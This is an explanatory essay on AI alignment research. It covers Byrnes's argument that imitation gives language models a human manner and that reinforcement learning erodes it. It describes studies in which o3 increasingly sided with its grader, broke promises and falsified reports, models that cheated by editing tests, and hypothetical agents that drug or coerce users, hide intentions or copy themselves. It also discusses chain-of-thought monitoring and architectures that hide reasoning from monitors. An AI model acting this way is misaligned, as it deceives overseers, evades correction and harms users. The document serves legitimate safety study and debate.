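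### Where the human manner comes from

A language model acquires its behaviour by copying its training text. If a text continues with the letter "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" at that point. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing similar happens in a brain. Someone listening to a conversation predicts sounds, but speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth, and no simple rule converts one into the other. People do copy each other, but only when they want to, whereas a model fresh from the first stage of training copies without wanting anything. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired friend does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does it.

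A language model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering as an assistant. If a user asks for the largest island in Indonesia, it may respond with more trivia questions, because a page containing that question could well be a quiz. But its output resembles human writing and reflects human habits and beliefs. Later training mostly selects among these patterns.

Byrnes estimates that 99 percent of a language model's competence comes from imitation. He illustrates this with invented odds of a model producing a difficult mathematical proof: one in $10^{50}$ before training, 0.1 percent after imitation, 1 percent after training on human preferences, and 30 percent after RL on problems that a computer can check. The odds improve by 49.5 powers of ten in total, and imitation accounts for 47 of them, or 95 percent. That result depends heavily on the first number, which is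 a guess about an untrained network that outputs noise. A user would care more about the last stages, which turn a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. Byrnes said in 2025 that his rule of thumb might stop holding if developers scaled up RL, which they have since done.

A language model learns its good manners from human writing, which gives some reason to take them at face value. In most writing, people who act kindly aren't hiding a plan to betray someone, so a model that copies kindness mostly copies the sincere sort. Training on human preferences then removes much of the rude or incoherent behaviour. It can't separate sincere kindness from a convincing act, because both look the same to whoever does the scoring, but Byrnes thinks it leaves the proportion between them roughly unchanged. He expects RL on checkable tasks to shift the proportion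 towards the act, because it rewards success by any means.

He doesn't think language models are simply human, either. They learn from fiction and dumps of raw data as well as ordinary writing, and they can generalise strangely. Users can trick them with odd prompts that would not fool a person, and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats.

### The same text in a different network

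If the behaviour comes from human text, different networks trained on the same text should behave similarly. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested this fairly directly in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a modern recurrent network (RWKV), each with between 130 and 169 million parameters. They repeated the experiment with six random seeds, each time giving all three designs the same text in the same order, about two billion tokens. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the log-probabilities that the different designs gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher.

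The models also went through the same phases. Their predictions first reflected how common each word is, then how often it follows the previous word, then longer and longer sequences. These simple statistics, together with a measure of how close a word's meaning is to its context, explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. This makes the agreement a little less impressive. After 80 steps, a high correlation mostly means that every model has learned which words are common. An average over ordinary sentences could also hide differences in rare situations, and the models were far too small to be useful assistants.

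*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) examined larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. The overall layout of the internal numbers differed a good deal between transformers and Mamba models. Much of the variation lay along a single direction in transformers but was spread over many in Mamba models. In Jamba2, a hybrid, each attention layer pushed the numbers towards the transformer's pattern, and the Mamba layers after it pushed them back.

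At close range the two designs were much more alike. For each of $N=10{,}000$ tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the $k=10$ other tokens with the most similar internal numbers in each model, and measured how many of these neighbours the models shared:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left|\mathcal N_X(i)\cap\mathcal N_Y(i)\right|}{k}$$

Transformers and Mamba models had a high overlap in neighbours at matching depths, whereas two unrelated models would share about 0.1 percent by chance. One transformer reached that high overlap within the first 4 percent of its training. Reading out facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital also took about the same number of dimensions in both designs.

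*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for individual features, the internal patterns that respond to particular concepts. Only 0.02 percent of them diverged, and these seemed to cluster at rigid points of grammar and document structure. The paper concludes that the statistics of the training data determine which concepts both designs learn.

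These findings fit the Platonic representation hypothesis, which researchers at MIT proposed in 2024. It holds that different kinds of networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. But the findings also fit a narrower explanation, that models which predict the same sort of text form similar representations of it. Telling the two apart would require comparing models with different data and objectives, and all three studies compared models that predict the next word.

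None of them included a text diffusion model. Such a model also learns to reproduce human writing, so if the imitation argument is right, it should have a broadly human manner. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's odd mistakes on easy puzzles suggest that architecture could still affect how a system fails.

### Agents that learn from consequences

Byrnes is worried about a different objective. He expects advanced AI to have more in common with MuZero, the game-playing system, than with a language model. A learned model of the world would predict what each plan leads to. A value function, which learns from past rewards, would judge those predictions, and the system would act on the plan that scored best. The contrast with imitation is clearest in what each kind of training maximises:

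$$\text{Imitation:}\quad \max_\theta\ \sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{\text{human}}\mid h_t\big)$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that a system with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The first formula includes human actions, but the second includes only the reward, so it doesn't penalize conduct that no decent person would consider unless that conduct lowers the reward.

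Such a system would still learn a lot about people by watching them. Byrnes imagines an observer with no social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer learns that people who queue there get ice cream and that nobody minds. But learning this doesn't make the observer want to queue or care whether Ahmed gets his ice cream. Most people feel some pull to fit in when they see others follow a rule, and Byrnes thinks this makes it hard for them to imagine a mind that doesn't. If cooperation served such an agent's goals in 95 percent of situations, it would cooperate in those and not in the other 5 percent.

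Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, develops this into a general argument. An AI that could found a company and run it for years would have to choose good actions far more often than chance allows, and Byrnes sees only two practical ways it could find them. It could copy skilled people, or it could want certain results and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. He argues that an AI that searches this way will by default use any means available, so that a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught lying, and a wish to make someone happy can lead to drugging them.

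The optimist objects that many minds are possible and that there is no reason to expect a random one to be ruthless. Byrnes replies that nobody picks minds at random. A random object, he argues, is more likely to be a clod of earth, which is harmless because it can't do anything, whereas the AI in question must by definition be able to do impressive things. This answers the objection about random minds, but it is less convincing against the claim that many *competent* designs are possible, because it then depends on a list of only two kinds of competent system. Humans belong to the second kind, consequentialists, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, so consequentialism alone doesn't determine how a system will behave.

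A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post about language models asked whether the algorithms that lead to advanced AI might turn out to be easy to control if they are unlike anything familiar. Byrnes replied that he was comparing language models with systems in which RL plays a much larger part, not with a complete unknown. He thinks that more RL generally makes AI less safe. His forecast therefore applies to one family of designs. It gives no reason to expect trouble from a state-space model that learns from text, and little basis for predicting how an algorithm nobody has imagined would behave.

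The observed examples come mainly from games. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a boat-racing agent that scored highly in a way its programmers never intended. Byrnes writes elsewhere that the boat went round in circles while on fire, collecting points. Both programs exploited a badly chosen score, but neither had any means of deceiving anyone, and the programmers could simply change the score.

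Some researchers reject the inference that a system trained with rewards will be motivated by reward. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* describes its author's regret at having spent thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking because of the idea that RL produces reward maximisers. Rewards strengthen whatever behaviour earned them, and a system can earn reward without having any concept of it.

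Byrnes partly agrees. He gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some alcoholics even take medicine that stops them from enjoying drink. A programmer might be alarmed if an AI did the equivalent, since it would be editing its own reward. For ordinary behaviour, Byrnes expects continued learning to pull an agent's values back towards the reward, because every action brings new feedback. After an irreversible step, such as copying itself to another computer, the feedback would come too late.

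### A reward for getting fit

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) also expect powerful agents to learn mainly from trial and error, but are much more hopeful about the result. Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton is a pioneer of RL. They argue that human judges limit what an AI can learn, because a judge may not recognise an idea better than their own. They would rather base rewards on measurable outcomes in the world, such as exam results, profits or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked an agent to "improve my fitness", a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust how it combined those signals according to how satisfied the user was.

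Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, asks what a very capable agent would do with a reward like that. A simple version shows the difficulty. Let $S$ be the steps that a wearable tracker records in a day, $Z$ the hours of sleep and $H$ the resting heart rate:

$$r=\frac{S}{10{,}000}+\frac{Z}{8}-\frac{H-60}{20}$$

The bad plans in the table follow Byrnes's examples, but the formula and the numbers are invented. In the last column, the programmer has stopped counting steps beyond 10,000.

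| Plan | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Heart rate | Reward | Reward with capped steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone | 4,000 | 6 | 75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coach the user well | 9,000 | 7.5 | 66 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Put the tracker on a paint shaker by day | 60,000 | 6 | 75 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Use the paint shaker and drug the user at night | 60,000 | 12 | 75 | 6.75 | 1.75 |
| Force the user to exercise | 40,000 | 8 | 55 | 5.25 | 2.25 |

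All three bad plans score higher than good coaching under the original formula. The cap alone fixes the paint shaker problem, but drugging the user still scores higher than coaching, and forced exercise moves into first place.

Suppose the programmer now adds up to two points for the user's own satisfaction rating. Coaching a delighted user earns 3.54, while forcing exercise on a furious one still earns 2.25, so coaching now scores higher, as the programmer wanted. But an agent that can force someone to exercise can probably also force them to give it the top rating, and forcing both earns 4.25.

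A weak agent couldn't do most of this, so the same formula might produce a good fitness coach. Byrnes thinks that is why the danger is easy to miss. Programmers train an agent, watch what goes wrong, change the reward and try again. This works well until an agent can anticipate and work around their corrections. It might then hide its intentions until they could no longer switch it off. He has criticized Yann LeCun's design for much the same reason.

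Silver and Sutton offer a partial answer, which is that the reward could change at the first signs of human concern, long before an agent told to make paperclips had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise one another's targets when somebody games them. An agent that learns from experience could also notice that it was upsetting people and adjust. They concede that such agents would leave people fewer chances to intervene and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

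Byrnes pictures their scheme as a small learning system inside the reward function that has one button for "good" and one for "bad" and chooses how to weigh a hundred signals from the world. He thinks this doesn't help, because every possible weighting leads a powerful agent to do something terrible. He calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The scheme could catch many mistakes if corrections come while the agent is still too weak to interfere with them. If they come later, the agent will treat the rating in the example above as another thing to control.

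A commenter on Byrnes's critique suggested that developers might have to solve most of this anyway to reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes thought ordinary debugging would be enough for the time being. In 2025 he expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without any new ideas. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the independent evaluator METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Byrnes was too optimistic, and the finding also counts against the commenter's suggestion, since models had become far more capable in the meantime.

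### Whether such a system could be kind

Humans are the most obvious reason to doubt that RL leads to ruthlessness. Byrnes thinks the brain runs on RL, yet most people care about others, so a brain-like AI might too. He agrees that this is possible and works on it full time. He guesses that the human genome builds compassion and the wish to follow norms into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what that code is. Sociopaths lack these drives and can still be clever, and Byrnes says that psychologists who tried to teach them empathy only made them better at faking it.

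Byrnes is more hopeful on this point than some other pessimists, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. Evolution shaped human behaviour indirectly, by selecting for drives that shaped what people learned, but programmers could write an AI's drives themselves. Byrnes also thinks an AI could care about how it acts as well as about results, as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does. A commenter doubted that this would last. An AI with a personal aversion to murder might build a successor without that aversion, whereas an AI that wanted more people to stay alive would have a reason to pass that goal on.

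His prediction therefore applies if developers copy the brain's way of learning but leave out its social drives. That could easily happen, because a company can sell a capable agent without knowing how to make it kind, and a reward for profit or exam results is far easier to write than one for compassion.

### More reinforcement in the same network

The comparisons of transformers with state-space models changed the network but kept the type of training the same. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, instead varied the training of a single network. They took four versions of o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training.

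They wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what people intended or to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Normally the two look identical, because the grader rewards what people intend. The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs that set them against each other. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers about a grader that likes one style of code and users who like another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ stands for the grader and $D$ for the other party, the measure is:

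$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe both parties because models that read about only one tended to assume the other agreed. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party in most cases.

On average across 14 coding tests, o3's preference for the grader grew as RL went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Its preferences changed fairly little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. If later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, their preferences should have changed in both kinds of conflict.

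Another test of honesty had the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in the run and multiplied them by 68 late in the run.

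The late version was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to score well. The extra RL seems to have made the model's honesty depend on the grader, rather than making it dishonest in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap.

Højmark and colleagues also examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by changing the tests. The beliefs of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about the grader shifted its coding style by 33 percentage points before it learned to cheat and by 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

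The evidence on how RL changes a model over time comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was uneven across the tests. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. Even so, the network's structure and its initial training on human text presumably stayed the same throughout the run, so the additional RL is the most likely cause of the increase. That supports the direction of Byrnes's argument. It also means that a familiar transformer can acquire motives that no one would have expected from its human text.

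### Systems that learn both ways

Many future systems could combine imitation with much more RL, as Greenblatt expects. Commenting on *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes a continuous range of systems from language models to MuZero.

Byrnes doubts that the human influence would last. He thinks language models will either keep relying on imitation and never get far beyond human knowledge, or get beyond it by learning from consequences. Claude's part in the Riemann proof does not fit well with his account of current models. Either imitation can reach further than he thought, or RL already supplies more of Claude's ability than his estimate of 99 percent from imitation allows. If RL does supply more, there is less reason to trust the model's good behavior.

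To explain his view, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep, and he argues that those decisions would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from human text would matter less and less.

A commenter on the February dialogue pointed out that people in the box would also judge ideas by results, and their social instincts would stop them from becoming ruthless. Perhaps a model could inherit something like those instincts from human text. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during that month. This explains why he expects the models in the box to make little progress, but less clearly why models that did make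 progress would have to lose their human attitudes.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model in which what a system learns from RL can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first. Imitation could therefore determine which of several equally rewarded strategies the system learns. In the simple model in *Physics of RL* (2026), however, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be. If both models capture something real, good habits learned from human text would delay reward-seeking without ruling it out, and training on more kinds of task would shorten the delay.

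## Could people still read its reasoning?

Researchers who suspect that a model has learned to please its grader can read the text it writes while it works. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. TNW (2026) puts the number of authors at around forty, and they include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The opportunity is fragile partly because it depends on architecture. Korbak said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that the threat he was probably most worried about was a move from transformers to designs that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, where nobody can follow it.

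### Why a transformer writes out long reasoning

A transformer computes in layers, from bottom to top. While it works on one token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from its own level or above. For example, if a result first appears at layer 30, layer 31 can use it when the model works on later tokens, but layer 5 never can. The model keeps most of these intermediate results in memory, but only higher layers can use them. Only the token that the model writes passes through all the layers again, starting from the bottom.

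Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model's layers can do only ten steps in a row. The model can do the first ten without writing anything down. Producing more tokens gets it past step ten only if those tokens carry the result forward. It therefore has to write down intermediate results, which a person can usually read.

The argument applies only to long chains of dependent steps. A transformer can consider many things in parallel in a single pass, and recent models answer fairly hard questions without writing out any reasoning. The argument implies that a model has to use the text somehow when it needs a long chain of steps, but not that the text is complete or honest.

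### Counting steps between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measurement. It treats a model's whole computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that can run in parallel add no depth, so a circuit can sum $n$ numbers with a depth of about $\log_2 n$ by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, until one number is left.

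Next, they mark the points in the circuit that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of computation between readable points:

$$\text{opaque serial depth}=\max_{u\in R}\ \min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

$R$ is the set of readable points and $u$ is one of them. $C$ is any circuit that computes $u$ from other readable points, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The depth is a minimum over circuits, so writing the same calculation in a clumsier way doesn't change it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the size of $C$, because otherwise an enormous table of stored answers could replace almost any calculation. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so they report the depth of one reasonable circuit as an upper bound.

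Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU as its last step, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (a single input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | 1 | 4 |
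| Output | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight neurons would raise the total only to 11, because adding eight numbers takes one more step than adding four. An extra hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13. The same pattern holds in real models. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, has about 27 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B but only 2.6 times the depth (11,662 against 4,490).

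Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how depth grows with size for other designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ is the number of tokens, $D$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps. $O(\cdot)$ means "grows no faster than", ignoring constant factors. The last column is an invented example with 50 layers, 100,000 tokens, 4,096 numbers per token and 10,000 reasoning steps. It also ignores constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

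| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $O(L(\log T+\log D))$ | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | $O((L+T)\log D)$ | 1.2 million |
| Latent chain of thought | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D))$ | 14.5 million |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between sessions | No bound in $L$, $T$ and $D$ | – |

In a transformer, the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through written text goes through the layers once. In a recurrent network, each layer also passes a state from one token to the next, so the path can extend across the whole length of the text as well as up through the layers. A latent chain of thought feeds the top layer's numbers back into the bottom layer in place of a written token, so the path can go through all the layers again at every step. With a lasting memory of unreadable numbers, the model can continue the path from one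 session to the next, and the size of the network doesn't limit the path's length.

The recurrent bound is a worst case, and the state-space models that come closest to the frontier fall well below it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the safety group Redwood Research, point out that Mamba usually runs one token at a time but has a mathematically equivalent parallel form. That form adds only a logarithmic amount of depth. In Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, a different kind of recurrent layer adds somewhat more. Recurrence alone is therefore a poor guide to whether people could read a model's reasoning, and a hybrid that looks quite unlike a transformer may still have to write its reasoning down.

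Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that a mixture of experts lowers depth. Their example has a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same automated method. But their example has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which probably explains much of the difference.

All of these figures depend on deciding what people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer no exact rule for that. They suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the reasoning from the supposedly readable part alone, and looking at how developers trained that part. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people probably means roughly what it appears to mean. But RL also rewards the model for making the text useful to itself, and much more RL could make the text less readable.

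### The DiffusionGemma study

The answer to that question can change a depth figure enormously. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind, their employer, had adapted from its ordinary Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. From each step to the next it passes on the current draft and, for every position $i$ in the block, a list of numbers $s_i$:

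$$s_i=\sum_v p_i(v)\,w_v$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ at that position, and $w_v$ is the list of numbers that normally represents $v$. The result blends all the tokens the model is considering. Anyone can read the draft, but a blend of thousands of tokens could encode almost any information.

If people can't read the blends, the steps form one long hidden calculation with a depth of up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the depth of the matching Gemma 4 model (21,235). If people can read them, each step ends at a readable point and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

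Engels and colleagues tested which figure was closer to the truth by removing most of the information from the blends. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 percent, made the rest uniform, and ran the model on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Its scores did not fall, so they had not depended on information in the unlikely tokens. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position worked equally well.

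To check whether the surviving tokens were a private code, the researchers ran the model on 800 real user prompts and compared these tokens with the final text. Even in the first steps, more than 85 percent of the tokens above the 3 percent threshold matched or resembled a final word within ten places of their position, so the blends were mostly guesses about the answer. The eight-token version was less reassuring, because late in the process the model is often nearly certain of one token, and the researchers couldn't explain the other seven or rule them out as a channel for hidden reasoning.

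In separate tests, another model read the outputs of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 and tried to work out things about their reasoning, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced it. The results were similar for both. However, the answers spanned many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, so between blocks it reasons much like an ordinary model. Nobody has yet tested how well a monitor can follow reasoning that fits inside a single block.

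An experiment by Engels and colleagues gives some reason to expect trouble there. They gave the model a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". Sometimes it wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it, so the finished text was missing a number that the answer had depended on. A monitor with access to every draft could have seen the 3, but it would have had to read much more text.

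People can sometimes read a model's drafts without learning how it reached its answer. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the explanation. It drafted 9, filled in the explanation and then changed the 9 to 8. The order of events is clear enough in that case, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if one draft of an answer contains an 8 and the next a 7, a reader learns that the model changed its guess but not why.

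Engels and colleagues warn against extending their result to other systems. Google built the blends out of the numbers that stand for words, which keeps them close to something readable, and another developer might not do this. A larger block would leave room for more reasoning between finished pieces of text, and heavy training on right answers could change what the blends contain. The study shows that an architecture whose design looks opaque can turn out to be fairly readable, but the researchers needed detailed access to the model to find that out.

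### The full-bandwidth transformer

Latent feedback, which adds a second route from the top of the network to the bottom, raises the same problem in a more ordinary model. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, Johns Hopkins and Princeton call their version the full-bandwidth transformer because a written token carries so little. Their one-billion-parameter model chooses each token from about 100,000, which conveys at most 17 bits of information. The top-layer state behind that choice is a list of 1,536 numbers, or about 25,000 bits at ordinary precision. A standard transformer discards this state as soon as it has chosen the token. The full-bandwidth transformer feeds it back:

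$$u_t=\big(W^H h_{t-1}\big)\odot\sigma\big(W^G e_t\big),\qquad h_t=f_\theta(u_t;\,C_t)$$

In this equation, $e_t$ is the list of numbers for the token just written, and $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer state that produced it. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are grids of learned weights. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the token sets how much of each part of the old state carries through. The transformer $f_\theta$ takes the result, $u_t$, into its bottom layer along with $C_t$, the stored results for earlier tokens, and outputs the new top-layer state $h_t$.

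Such a model is awkward to train because feedback forces it to process the positions in a text one after another, whereas a transformer normally learns from all of them at once. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this delay by running a whole text through the network two or three times, shifting the top-layer states along by one position between runs. They do this in only a quarter of the training batches, towards the end. With at most two runs, the feedback became unstable over longer stretches of text, but using three runs in 3 percent of the batches fixed this.

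Overall, the gain is equivalent to training on roughly 1.5 times as much text, but it varies from test to test. A version trained on 400 billion tokens and then taught to follow instructions scored 71.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A standard model scored 68.4 percent after training on the same amount of text and 70.1 percent after a trillion tokens. On MATH-500, a harder test, the same version did slightly worse than its standard counterpart unless it processed the question twice.

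The extra runs raise training compute by 28 to 50 percent, which offsets most of the compute a developer would save by training on less text. The main savings are in data, which is becoming scarce, and in running the model, since feedback adds less than 1 percent to the computation needed to produce each token.

The effect on readability could be much larger. The model has 24 layers and handles texts of up to 8,192 tokens in its main training, so its computation can run through as many as 196,608 layers without passing through a written token. A standard model of the same shape also goes through that many layers in sequence, but it has to pass through a written token after every 24. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their change makes monitoring harder. It is unclear how much of this extra unwritten computation the model uses, since the reduction in its written reasoning was smaller after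 they taught it to follow instructions.

A change like this is cheap enough for groups outside the leading laboratories to make. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 400-billion-token run took about $3\times10^{21}$ operations, which would cost about $2,000 at Greenblatt's 2025 price for computing. The code is public, and the loop that generates text differs from the standard one by two lines. Wang and colleagues suggest adding feedback to open models that are already partly trained, though they haven't tried it. Several other groups published similar designs in 2026. Even if the leading laboratories all agreed to avoid latent feedback, a startup or university group could still build it into a small model without any theoretical advance.

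There are still obstacles to building a frontier model this way. Feedback hasn't been tested on larger models, and it complicates RL, which often trains a model on answers written by a slightly different version of it. To score those answers exactly, the developer has to rebuild the hidden states one token at a time. Wang and colleagues propose shortcuts but haven't tested them in RL. Because much of frontier models' ability now comes from RL, this difficulty could delay adoption more than the cost of the initial training.

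### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in its forthcoming model, Astra. Kahn (2026) collected reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the change "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

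Some of the alarm came from a misunderstanding of the technique. Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, and that a looped model can still write a chain of thought. Kahn is therefore wrong to write that its only readable output is its final answer. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger ordinary model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper on monitoring, replied within hours that "the depth of the computation graph" in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, looping had not taken Astra far beyond the depth of existing models. Arike (2026) found this reassuring in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, since a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer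 model that runs them once.

The reply left several questions open. Ryan Greenblatt asked whether the number of loops was a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. A developer can sometimes run a looped transformer for more passes with little or no retraining, whereas adding layers to an ordinary one means training a new model. Greenblatt also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without writing, and whether its design would make a much deeper successor more attractive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

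Some evidence suggests that very deep looping isn't worthwhile. According to a literature summary that Arike asked an AI model to write, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 was trained with an average of 32 loops, but the largest published looped model, from July 2026, has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops. Arike had not read most of the papers it summarized, and all of the models are far from the frontier.

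Pachocki did not specify whether his figure counts the depth for each token or over a whole answer, or how Astra stores its results. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (MBaert, 2026) describes a looped design in which the two depths differ, because later passes overwrite the stored results of earlier ones to save memory. Suppose the model makes ten passes for each token but has room to store the results of only five. The sixth pass's result then replaces the first's. When the model starts on the next token, its first pass reads the sixth pass's result from the previous token, so a hidden calculation can continue from token to token. The depth over a whole answer therefore grows with the answer's length, even though the depth for each token stays small.

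MBaert also gave OpenAI's models long chains of simple arithmetic with their written reasoning turned off. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4. Some of the problems had statistical shortcuts. On new versions designed to remove them, every model did worse, but Astra still outperformed the rest by about a factor of three. This was one person's test of one narrow skill, and better training could explain the result without any hidden loop. One commenter replied that OpenAI had made other statements ruling out recurrence, and that those would be close to lies if Astra worked as MBaert feared. Still, the test suggests that models "within a factor of two" of each other in depth can differ by much more in silent reasoning.

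OpenAI released Astra to selected customers that same week. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Pachocki blames causes other than architecture, but Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear. They think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit Pachocki's statement.

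### Redwood's stricter measure

Much of this argument was about an undefined quantity, which Sheffield and colleagues try to define. They still count operations between readable points, but set stricter conditions for what counts as readable. The model must first have learned to produce human material, such as text or code, at that point. Its developers must not have added new symbols or continuous values to what it can produce there, or modified it to treat ordinary words as a code for some other kind of data. Training must not trace errors backwards through the point, as it does through ordinary layers, because that could turn the words into arbitrary signals. Developers can check all these conditions before training starts.

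The stricter rule reverses the favourable verdict on DiffusionGemma. Sheffield and colleagues count its blends as unreadable, regardless of what Engels and colleagues decoded, because they include values that never appeared in training on text. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that decoding will work as well on larger models. They count a diffusion model that passes on only its draft as shallow, but suspect its reasoning would be harder to follow than ordinary written steps.

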